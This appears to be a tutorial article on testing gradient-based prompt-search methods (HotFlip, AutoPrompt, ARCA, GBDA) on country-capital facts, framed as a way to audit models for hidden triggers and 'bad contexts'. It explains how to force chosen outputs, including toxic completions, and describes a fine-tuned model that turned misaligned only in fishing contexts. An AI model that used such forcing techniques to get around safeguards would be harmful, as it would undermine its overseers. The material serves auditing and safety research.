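# Testing prompt-search methods on factual recall tasks

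## What a factual recall test bed is and why it is used

A factual recall test bed is a set of simple facts, such as countries and their capitals, on which researchers test methods that search for inputs to a language model. Researchers know the correct answer before the search begins and can check any result by running the model once. Developers hope to use these methods on harder problems, such as finding a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour or an innocent-looking request that draws a dangerous reply, where nobody can describe the right input in advance.

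### The search problem

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that still serves in many of these experiments, has 50,257 of them. Inside the model each input token becomes a long list of numbers, a stack of layers transforms those lists step by step, and at the end comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the probability of that token is

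$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

To write more than one token, a program picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has exactly one output. Random sampling can produce several different outputs from the same prompt, which makes it harder to work backwards from output to prompt. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) therefore assume greedy decoding in *GPT, But Backwards* whenever they have only the output text.

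Prompt search is this work in reverse. The model stays fixed, the researcher chooses a target output $o$ of $n$ tokens, and the search looks for the prompt $x$ of $m$ tokens that makes the target most probable:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{V}^m} \log p(o \mid x), \qquad \log p(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The sum on the right scores each target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it.

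Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, derived this score from a stricter requirement, that greedy decoding from $x$ produce exactly $o$. A prompt either meets that requirement or fails it, while the log-probability also measures how close a failed prompt came. If $p(o \mid x)$ is above one half, every factor in the product is also above one half, so each target token is the most likely one at its step and greedy decoding must produce the target. Below one half this is not guaranteed, though Jones and colleagues found that greedy decoding often produced the target at much lower probabilities. Researchers therefore search with the score and check the result by decoding. Jones and colleagues also barred the prompt and the target from sharing any token, since otherwise a search can succeed by copying the answer into the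 prompt.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, far too many to try. Most methods therefore use white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal values as well as its output text. This lets a program compute a gradient, the direction and rate at which the score changes when the input changes slightly. The gradient suggests which token swaps might help, and the search algorithms differ in how they use it.

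### Eliciting bad contexts

In AI safety, the main reason for such a search is a problem that Irving and colleagues described in 2025 as "eliciting bad contexts". A model may behave well on every input its testers have tried but lie or slip a flaw into code on some other input, perhaps a closely related one, and the task is to find that input. AISI's *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, frames the problem as whether a model holds enough information to construct the contexts in which it might behave maliciously. The institute is interested partly because developers could use such contexts to build training data closer to what the model will meet in use, which would make good behaviour more likely to carry over.

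Models that fit the description already exist. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a set of recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip became a fishing trip. A tester who asked only the ordinary questions would have passed this model. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had built the recipe collection themselves, but an outside auditor who receives the finished model would not know what was in its training data.

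An auditor can easily check a suspect string by running the model on it and looking at the output, as long as they can recognise bad behaviour on sight. Finding a string to check is harder. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows in advance which contexts cause problems, or whether a particular model has any. So when a search finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model has no bad context of the kind in question, which would be a reason to release it, or has one that the search missed, which would be a reason to keep looking.

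Jones and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem. They took toxic phrases from online comments and used three search methods to look for prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, would complete with those phrases. On three-token phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those failures may have been inevitable, because there may be phrases that no prompt produces under greedy decoding. They therefore counted only the phrases for which at least one run of one method had succeeded. By that count, their own method succeeded on 58% of three-token phrases with GPT-2, compared with 29% and 4% for the other two. This count is fair for comparing methods, but it understates how much a method misses, because it excludes phrases on which all three methods failed, even if a prompt for them exists. Jones and colleagues list certifying that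 a model lacks a given failure among the tasks they leave unresolved.

### What a fact supplies

Suppose the target output is "Paris" and the researcher has already seen the model answer "Paris" to the prompt "The capital of France is". That prompt is five tokens long, so a search over five-token prompts has at least one solution. If the search finds none, the search method is at fault.

The guarantee holds only if the researcher has run that prompt on the same model, because a small model may continue the sentence with something other than the capital. Studies of factual recall commonly filter their material in this way. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) kept only the queries that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same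 Way?* (2025) likewise uses 100 sentences that the model under study had completed correctly. The guarantee is also lost if the rules of the search exclude the known prompt. For example, a researcher who bans the word "France" to make the task more interesting no longer knows that a solution exists.

The standard way of writing such facts comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which had a different purpose, to measure how much a model had learned about the world from its training text. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation in the main part of their collection, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They then filled in the subject, left the object blank, and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. The collection,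 LAMA (for "language model analysis"), draws most of its facts from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It covers 41 Wikidata relations with at most 1,000 facts for each, about 34,000 in all. A later review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), describes LAMA as one of the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. CounterFact, the later collection that Geva and colleagues used, also has a subject, relation and object for each fact.

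LAMA provides the subject and relation and tests whether a model predicts the object. Prompt search fixes the object and looks for the text that should come before it, so researchers can reuse the existing collections almost unchanged, along with some design decisions that suit the new purpose. Petroni and colleagues included only single-token objects because longer answers introduce extra decoding settings that would make the measurement less clear. A single-token target also simplifies prompt search, since the sum in the score has only one term and the check is whether that token ranks first.

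Questions about capital cities produce especially clean answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built a set of 248 country-capital pairs in a single format. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital to see whether it would repeat the false city or recall the true one. The model answered with one of those two cities at least 80% of the time, and Yu and colleagues chose the task for that lack of noise. The single format matters as much as the clean answers for testing a search method. With a couple of hundred items that differ only in their content, a researcher can report a success rate and compare two methods on equal terms, which is much stronger evidence than a striking prompt found for one target.

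Factual recall tasks also have harmless target outputs. The paper by Jones and colleagues opens with a warning to readers, and many of the prompts its search found are unpleasant to print, while a list of prompts that produce "Warsaw" is inoffensive. Harmless targets, such as the name of a capital, also keep refusal training from affecting the results. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, so a search for a harmful output may fail because of that training even if the search itself was sound.

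Finally, researchers know something about what goes on inside a model when it completes a fact. Take "Beats Music is owned by", to which the answer is "Apple". According to Geva and colleagues the process has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model gathers many attributes of the subject at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 these include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Information about the relation (here, ownership) passes to the last position of the prompt, where the answer will appear.
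3. That last position draws the matching attribute out of the subject's representation, usually by attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions.

They saw the third step's extraction in about 70% of predictions, so even in 2023 the account didn't cover a good share of cases. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at the first step in two newer models with 8 billion parameters each. They found that for most facts, several layers had to process the subject, often with unneeded layers in between, and at least one other set of layers could do the same job. They conclude that the storage and retrieval of knowledge is "far from being well understood".

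Factual recall is still useful for testing prompt search because a researcher can compare the model's internal activity on a found prompt with its activity on the ordinary question. Most bad behaviours have no ordinary case to compare with. But if the model can recall a fact by several routes, a found prompt that uses an unusual route may still be drawing on stored knowledge, so a difference in internal activity doesn't prove otherwise.

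### Forcing, recovery and knowledge

If a search returns a prompt and the model answers "Paris", the search has forced that output. It has not necessarily recovered the prompt that someone had in mind, and it has not shown that the model knows the capital of France. Discussions of prompt search easily conflate these three claims, and each needs its own test.

Forcing has the simplest test, which is to run the model with greedy decoding and compare the output with the target. It doesn't matter how the prompt produces the target. In one task from Graham and colleagues, a search could rewrite one sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in the medical sense. This counts as forcing, even though no human editor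 would have thought of it. Forcing is also a low bar, because almost any output can be forced by some input.

Recovery means finding the particular input someone used or trigger someone planted, and the test compares the found tokens with the original ones. A prompt can force an output without recovering the original input. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) took questions and answers from a public collection and searched for prompts that would make a small model give each answer. One question asked who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the collection's answer was Roger Federer. One method found a jumble of symbols containing the Russian word for "most" and the fragment "tennisimen", and another found a nearly grammatical question about a 2018 award for the world's best men's player. The model answered "Roger Federer" to both. Neither prompt is the original question,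 so a prompt that forces the right output may not be the original one, even if it is readable.

A one-word output cannot identify the exact prompt that produced it, because there are far more possible prompts than outputs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257 one-token outputs but about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts, or on average about $6 \times 10^{18}$ prompts per output. Skapars and colleagues measured the effect on a very small model with inputs of up to three random tokens. Their search recovered the exact input 0.7% of the time when given one token of output text, and 99.9% of the time when given the full set of logits for that position. A factual recall task with a one-word answer is therefore a fair test of forcing but a hopeless test of exact recovery, unless the researcher also supplies the logits. Someone looking for a planted trigger usually wants exact recovery. In the part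 of their benchmark that uses models with planted triggers, Graham and colleagues make identifying the trigger the primary task and list producing the behaviour separately.

LAMA was originally meant to draw out what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound, because a model that fails on one wording of a question may succeed on another. Prompt search can raise the bound by finding a wording that works, but because it uses the correct answer to do so, it can also find prompts that produce the answer without drawing on any knowledge. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of US senators, one result was "Russia USPS chairman", which the model completed with "Ed Markey". USPS is the American postal service, and Markey is a senator from Massachusetts, so the completion doesn't express a fact the model could know.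 A test of knowledge has to separate what the model had stored from what the search put into the prompt. If the facts are about countries, for instance, the test can try the wording on countries that weren't used in the search.

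## Choosing the facts and the target outputs

### One relation with one right answer

Yu and colleagues' set of countries and capitals is a good model for a test set. Every answer is a city, so any capital can serve as a wrong answer for any other country. They got 62,992 prompts from one short list by pairing countries with wrong capitals. Each country has a single expected answer, so a program can sort the outputs into the true city, the false city and everything else.

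The "everything else" group can be larger than the reported overall figure of at most 20%. On the full set, Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the true city 43% of the time and the false one 26%, which leaves 31% for other outputs.

Results from a narrow set of facts may also not carry over to other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues made Pythia-1.4b give the false city 86% of the time by rescaling one attention head (a small unit inside an attention layer). On CounterFact, which mixes many kinds of fact, the same rescaling made both true and false answers rarer and invalid ones more common. A search method tuned on capitals could be just as specialised, so the finished method is worth testing on a second relation, such as countries and currencies.

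### Checking that the model can complete the fact

A known solution exists only for facts that the model completes correctly, and a single phrasing is a poor test of whether it does. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, measured how much the phrasing matters. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, on invented country-capital pairs in two stages. The first stage used 1,000 facts, written as plain statements for one copy and in five forms for the other, including a question and a label with a colon. The second stage used 1,000 new facts for both copies, all written as "The capital of X is Y," so any later difference between the copies came from the first stage.

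They then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight ways. These are six of the eight, with the share of capitals that each copy produced, averaged over eight training runs:

| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
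| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The first copy had learned the facts, as the top row shows, but it never produced one after "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training on the new facts left accuracy on that request at zero, while changing the colon to "is" raised it to 0.948. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the last few tokens before the answer matched the training sentence. Across sixteen requests, it averaged 0.02 when only the final token matched and 0.97 when the final four did. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request changed accuracy very little.

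These were invented facts that the model had read about eleven times in one wording. A model meets a real capital in many wordings, so its recall should be less sensitive to the prompt's wording, but wording still matters. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, put 15 countries into 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small tended to continue "The capital of X is" with safe words such as "not". When they wrote "X's capital is" instead, the model leaned towards "located" and its confidence in the right city fell. Starting the prompt with an example of another country and its capital removed the difference between the two wordings. But the example also lengthens the known prompt from five tokens to about twelve, which makes the search harder, so a larger model may be the better remedy.

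The kind of task matters as well as the wording. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six forms: plain completion, filling a blank, an open question, multiple choice, picking the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. They followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through 105 saved stages of training. If a model keeps each fact in one shared store, a fact available in one form should be available in every other form the model has learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. Plain completion did worst, with only 31.9% of facts available when predicted, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice.

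The test used to select facts should have the same form as the search, so a multiple-choice quiz is a bad way to select facts for a search that uses plain completion. For a chat model, both should use a question in the model's own chat format, because an unfinished sentence doesn't fit that format well.

Researchers set the pass mark in different ways:

- Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, sample eight answers to each of four questions, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. A model knows the fact only if more than half of the gradable answers to every question are right.
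- Elhelo and colleagues average the probability of the answer's first token over ten paraphrases, adjust it for chance, and require more than 0.6.
- Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, require the answer to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases.

Prompt search has slightly different requirements from all three. At least one exact prompt must make the model give the answer first under greedy decoding, so that the search is guaranteed to have a solution. Other phrasings are needed to show that the answer does not depend on one particular wording. Reverse questions are unnecessary.

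The model may still know a fact that fails the filter, so the rejected facts make poor examples of missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the tested facts when given the original context, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without step-by-step reasoning.

### Correct answers that come from shallow cues

A model can also pass the filter without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which many studies of recall have used. They found that 510 of the answers could have come from shallow cues, and only about 478 looked like recall of the exact fact. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so there is no way to test whether the model answers consistently, and some of the 478 may be guesses.

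The first of three filters checks for prompt bias, the most common problem, where the template suggests the answer regardless of the subject. This filter replaces the subject with a word like "It" and looks for the original answer among the model's top ten predictions. The second checks for name bias, as when a model assigns a person with an Italian-sounding name to Italy. The third checks for overlap in spelling between subject and answer.

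The first and third filters are easy to apply to capitals. A tester can run the prompt "The capital of the country is" and drop every city in the top ten predictions, which removes at most ten items. For overlap, a tester can use the rule from *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), whose list of 367 capitals leaves out any country, state or province that shares all or most of its name with its capital, such as Mexico or Luxembourg.

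Name bias is harder to remove. Saynova and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL invented towns and asked which country each was the capital of. In 938 cases the model was consistent across phrasings even though none of the filters had found a cue. The researchers suspect that the sound of a town's name hints at a country. A country's name could hint at a city in the same way, which is one reason to include invented facts in a test.

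### Short answers, and keeping them out of the prompt

One-token answers are simple to score, and *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) limits its experiments to them because searching for prompts that produce longer outputs takes much more computation. Whether a capital is one token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the data that Saynova and colleagues built for Llama 2, the model's prediction is "Bed" for Bedford and "Constantin" for Constantinople. If a tester accepts first tokens like these, San José and San Salvador can become the same target. Jang and colleagues avoided this by giving each invented capital a first token that no other capital shared.

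Spelling causes smaller errors. Lv and colleagues list the American capital as "Washington. D.C.", and the extra full stop would make an exact comparison fail. Elhelo and colleagues ignore differences in spacing and capital letters, and check three more tokens for the full answer. This lenient matching is sensible for deciding which facts a model has, but a search should target one exact token.

The search also needs a list of banned tokens so that it can't copy the answer into the prompt. Banning only the answer's token is not enough, since the search can build the name from fragments, drop the leading space or use another language ("Roma" for Rome). A tester can catch most of these by decoding each found prompt to text and rejecting those that contain the city's name in any common spelling.

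*AutoPrompt* (2020), an early method for finding prompts by gradient, goes further by excluding all proper nouns, and every answer in its training facts, from the tokens it searches over. This would normally rule out "The capital of France is", the guaranteed solution. *AutoPrompt* avoids the problem by keeping the subject fixed and searching only for the tokens around it. A tester can do the same for capitals by fixing "France" and letting the search fill three positions before it and one after. The known prompt still fits, and the search can't add another name.

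### Common and rare countries, and facts set aside

Success on famous countries may not carry over to obscure ones. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in the 210 million documents of Pythia's training text and divided them into ten groups of about 25, with Beijing in the top group of capitals. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its true capital instead of the false one in the prompt. As models grew larger, they learned the frequent capitals first. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap persists in much stronger models, whose recall was often more than 25 percentage points higher for popular facts than for rare ones.

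A filter for correct answers removes mostly rare countries. The one-token rule does the same, because tokenizers keep whole tokens for frequent strings. Testers should balance the set by frequency after filtering and report success separately for each frequency group, noting that "rare" means rare among the remaining countries. If the training text is not public, they can use Wikipedia page views to estimate frequency, as Saynova and colleagues did.

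Some facts should stay out of the search. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) describes two early prompt-finding projects, including *AutoPrompt*, that collected separate facts for the search and excluded everything in the LAMA collection, which they used to test the prompts. That split suits a search for one wording that works across a whole relation. When each country gets its own search, setting facts aside instead protects the final score from tuning, because a researcher can adjust the number of steps, the prompt length and the random restarts until the results look good. Jang and colleagues used 300 facts to choose the settings for one intervention and recorded the choice before scoring it on the other 300.

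### True, false and planted targets

With "France" fixed in the prompt, the target can be the true answer, "Paris", or a false one, such as "Rome". A false target requires a fixed subject because an unrestricted search could return "The capital of Italy is", for which "Rome" is the correct answer.

When the target is the true answer, a failed search is evidence against the search method, but a successful one does not show that the prompt it found made the model use the stored fact, because searches often reach wrong answers too. *What's the Magic Word?* searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would force a chosen next token. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the true next token. With Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it also succeeded at least 89% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens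 the model had rated most likely, and at most one of those can be the true continuation. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could force even some of the least likely tokens.

There may be no prompt that produces a false target, so little can be concluded from a failure to reach one. False targets are useful for comparison with true ones. If a method reaches "Rome" as often and as quickly as "Paris" under identical rules, the stored link between France and Paris is not helping the search, and success on true targets is not evidence that the model knows the fact. The false city should be about as common as the true one, because Yu and colleagues found that models adopt a common false city less readily than a rare one.

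It also helps to know how easily the answer changes without any search. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) puts several kinds of text before "The capital of Germany is", including a true statement about France, the sentence "Computers are useful." and a single random word. A tester can use the irrelevant ones as a baseline. If they already stop the model from answering "Berlin", finding a prompt that does the same by search achieves little.

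For a planted target, the researcher invents a country and its capital and trains the model on the pair. The model cannot have learned the fact elsewhere, and the researcher knows the exact sentence that taught it and how many times the model was trained on that sentence. The original model, before this training, serves as a control. Of the three kinds of target, a planted fact is the closest to a hidden trigger, where training also makes a particular input cause a particular output. It is less like ordinary knowledge, and Jang and colleagues warn that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms. Their table also shows that a model may recall a planted fact only when the prompt ends much like the training sentence, so a search that starts from "- Capital of X:" may make no progress even though the model has learned the fact.

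### A test set of fifty countries

The following specification combines these choices for an open model that completes plain text. The numerical thresholds are judgements, and a tester should fix them before running any search.

1. Start from a full list of countries and territories. Drop those that share most of their name with their capital (Singapore), have more than one capital (Bolivia), have recently moved or renamed it (Burundi, Kazakhstan), or have a capital with the same name as another on the list (Jamaica and Norfolk Island both have a Kingston).
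2. Keep only capitals that are a single token, with a leading space, in the model's own tokenizer.
3. Run five phrasings with greedy decoding: "The capital of X is", "The capital city of X is", "I know that the capital of X is", "As we all know, the capital of X is" and "X's capital is". Keep a country if the capital comes first in the opening phrasing and in at least three of the others.
4. Run "The capital of the country is" and drop every capital in the top ten.
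5. Rank the remaining countries by frequency, cut the list into five equal groups and draw ten from each.
6. Use three countries from each group for tuning and lock away the other seven. That gives 15 for tuning and 35 for the final test.
7. Give each country its true capital as one target and, as the other, the capital of the next country in the same group and the same part of the split. Each capital then appears once as a true target and once as a false one.
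8. Fix the country's name and search over three tokens before it and one after. Ban all proper nouns, nationality words such as "Italian", and every spelling of the target.
9. For planted targets, train a copy of the model on ten invented pairs written as "The capital of X is Y." Confirm that the copy completes them and the original does not.

If fewer than fifty countries remain after the fourth step, the tester can use a larger model or include two-token capitals and score them separately. A small model like GPT-2 small may well fall short of fifty because it often continues with "not".

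Thirty-five final items are enough to detect a large difference between two methods but not a small one. If a method succeeds on half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Running both methods on the same countries and comparing the results country by country makes better use of so few items than comparing totals.

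## Running the search, step by step

GPT-2 has about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token prompts, and testing them all at a million per second would take ten billion years. Fixing "France" in the prompt, as the fifty-country test set does, leaves four open positions, and testing every combination at that rate would still take about 200,000 years.

Changing one position at a time takes much less compute. If the other tokens stay the same, only 50,257 prompts are possible, and a program can test them all. But a search may need hundreds of changes, and a tester has to repeat the search for every country and target. Most methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist promising tokens and run the model only on those.

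### The token-swap algorithm

The list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model is its embedding, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. Write $e_v$ for the embedding of token $v$, and $s(x) = \log p(o \mid x)$ for the score of prompt $x$. The gradient $g_i$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$ yields a straight-line estimate of the score after a swap:

$$s(x_{i \to v}) \approx s(x) + (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \log p(o \mid x)$$

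Here $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and the dot is a dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The terms $s(x)$ and $e_{x_i} \cdot g_i$ are the same for every candidate, so a program can rank the candidates by $e_v \cdot g_i$ alone. A single matrix multiplication gives this value for every token in the vocabulary.

The full search goes as follows:

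1. Fill the open positions with random permitted tokens.
2. Run the model with greedy decoding. If the output is the target, save the prompt and stop.
3. Take an open position $i$ and compute $g_i$ with a backward pass, a calculation that works back through the layers from the score to the embeddings.
4. Compute $e_v \cdot g_i$ for every token, drop the banned ones and keep the $k$ highest.
5. Put each of these $k$ tokens into position $i$ in turn, run the model and record the exact score.
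6. Keep the token with the best exact score, or the current token if none of the $k$ beats it.
7. Move to the next open position and return to step 2. After the last position, go back to the first.
8. If the search reaches its limit without success, start again from new random tokens.

In a common alternative to step 6, used in Jones and colleagues' pseudocode for their method, the best of the $k$ candidates always replaces the current token, even if the current token scored higher. The score can then fall, which sometimes gets a search out of a dead end, but the program has to store the best prompt found so far.

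The ban in step 4 can be based on spelling. Jones and colleagues ignore capitals and spaces and exclude any token of more than three letters that begins with all but the last letter of a target token. If the target is "Paris", this excludes "Parisian". It also excludes "parity", but that is a small loss. Fragments of three letters or fewer, such as "Pa", are still allowed.

### One update by hand

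Suppose the target is "Paris", "France" is fixed, and the search may change only the token before it. Six tokens are available, each with an invented embedding of two numbers $(a, b)$. The toy model has one answer besides "Paris", with a logit of 0, and its logit for "Paris" depends on the open token:

$$z = 4a + 2b - a^2 - 5, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The search starts from "blue", at $(1, 0)$. There $z = 4 - 1 - 5 = -2$, so $p = 0.12$ and the model gives the other answer.

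The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1 - p$, and the slopes of $z$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $4 - 2a$ and $2$. The gradient at "blue" is therefore

$$g = (1 - 0.12) \times (4 - 2,\ 2) = (1.76,\ 1.76)$$

The table gives each token's dot product with this gradient. For the tokens that the search tests when $k = 3$, it also gives the exact probability of "Paris".

| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Exact probability of "Paris" |
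|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 3) | 8.81 | banned |
| cheese | (4, 0) | 7.05 | 0.007 |
| city | (2.5, 1) | 6.17 | 0.68 |
| capital | (1, 2) | 5.28 | 0.88 |
| blue (current) | (1, 0) | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| river | (0, 0.5) | 0.88 | not run |

The estimate ranks "cheese" first among the permitted tokens, but the exact check shows that "blue" is better and that "capital", ranked last of the three on the shortlist, is the best. The search inserts "capital", which raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.12 to 0.88, and greedy decoding now produces the target.

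The estimate fails for "cheese" because the score is nonlinear. At "blue", raising $a$ raises the logit, but the benefit shrinks as $a$ grows, and above $a = 2$ raising it further lowers the logit. The gradient describes only the slope at the starting point, and "cheese" is far from that point. The estimate gives "cheese" a log-probability of about $+3.2$, or a probability above 23, which is impossible, so the dot products are useful for little besides ranking.

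The example also shows how $k$ affects the search. With $k = 1$, the shortlist would contain only "cheese". A search that always accepts its best candidate would get worse, while one that rejects harmful swaps would stay on "blue". With $k = 2$, the search would choose "city" and miss "capital", which is better, because the exact check covers only candidates on the shortlist.

### HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA

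The swap estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find single letters whose replacement would make a news-sorting program choose the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP", for instance, moved a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto from World to Sci/Tech. *HotFlip* represented each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place for that letter and 0 everywhere else, and took the gradient with respect to that list. For a language model, this is equivalent to the dot product above, because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one embedding.

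HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap from one forward and one backward pass, and does not check these estimates against exact values. To make several changes, it uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once (ten in the main experiment) and adds up the estimated gains for each. An exact version would have to run the model on every possible change at every stage, which for a five-token GPT-2 prompt means about 250,000 runs per stage for each text in the beam.

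*AutoPrompt* added the shortlist and the exact check, so one update takes roughly a forward and a backward pass plus $k$ more forward passes. Because it looks for one wording for a whole relation, it uses one batch of facts to choose the candidates and a second to score them. It then returns the prompt that did best on facts held back from both. For the relation between musicians and their genre, it found "fireplacemade antique son alto", which goes between the musician's name and the blank. A search for a single country doesn't need the batches. The original also used models that can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, but with a model that writes from left to right, the blank has to come last.

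Jones and colleagues changed the place where the gradient is taken. Their method is ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. It draws $q$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_q$, puts each into position $i$, and averages the resulting gradients. For a prompt token and a fixed target, the estimate is

$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = e_v \cdot \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \log p(o \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, v_j, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_m) + C$$

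where $C$ is the same for every $v$ and doesn't affect the ranking. The program can process all $q$ versions as one batch, with a single backward pass.

They conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and describes the score over a wider region, since a straight-line estimate gets worse with distance from the point where the gradient was taken. The toy model shows the second effect. The gradient is $(-3.97, 1.99)$ at "cheese" and $(3.93, 1.96)$ at "river". The first components nearly cancel, so the average is $(-0.02, 1.98)$. The dot products are now 3.93 for "capital", 1.92 for "city" and $-0.09$ for "cheese", which puts the best token first and the worst last. This draw was lucky, because averaging "river" and "blue" instead would put "cheese" back on top. That is a reason to use more than two random tokens.

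ARCA can also change the output while it searches, using an extra term. This is for auditors who know what kind of output they want but not the exact words. When the target is fixed, the extra term doesn't affect the ranking, so Jones and colleagues credit the averaging when ARCA succeeds more often than *AutoPrompt* on fixed targets.

### Searching between the tokens

Other methods use a continuous relaxation, which temporarily drops the requirement that the input consist of real tokens. The search treats each open position as a free vector, updates it with ordinary gradient steps, and converts the result to tokens later. Each step takes little compute because there is no shortlist to run, but the conversion can undo everything the search has gained.

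In the toy model, small steps uphill from "blue" lead to about $(1.5, 0.7)$, where "Paris" has a probability of 0.54. But no token has that embedding, and snapping to the nearest one, "blue", brings the probability back to 0.12.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, deal with this by searching over probabilities. Their method, GBDA, keeps a table $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, which for five GPT-2 positions is about 250,000 adjustable numbers. At every step it turns each row into a set of weights:

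$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}) / T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + \epsilon_{iv}) / T\right)}$$

The $\epsilon_{ij}$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, chosen because adding them and taking the largest entry is equivalent to sampling a token. The model then receives the weighted average of all the embeddings, $\sum_j \tilde{\pi}_{ij} e_j$. The temperature $T$ controls how mixed that average is. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on one token, so the input is close to real text. At higher values, the blend is smoother and easier to improve by gradient steps, but less like the final prompt.

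After the search, GBDA samples real tokens from the table and tests them. Some samples fail even if the search went well, because a blend of tokens can work when none of those tokens works alone. In the toy model, an equal blend of "cheese" and "capital" has the embedding $(2.5, 1)$, which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.68. Sampling from that blend returns "cheese" half the time, and "cheese" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.007. Guo and colleagues therefore keep drawing until a sample succeeds or they reach a maximum number of samples.

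Snapping to the nearest token after every step avoids the problem with snapping only at the end, but Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that the search can then get stuck. If the nearest tokens are far apart and the steps are small, the vector snaps back to where it started each time. In the toy model, with a step size of 0.1, the first step from "blue" reaches $(1.18, 0.18)$, which snaps back to "blue", so the search never moves to another token.

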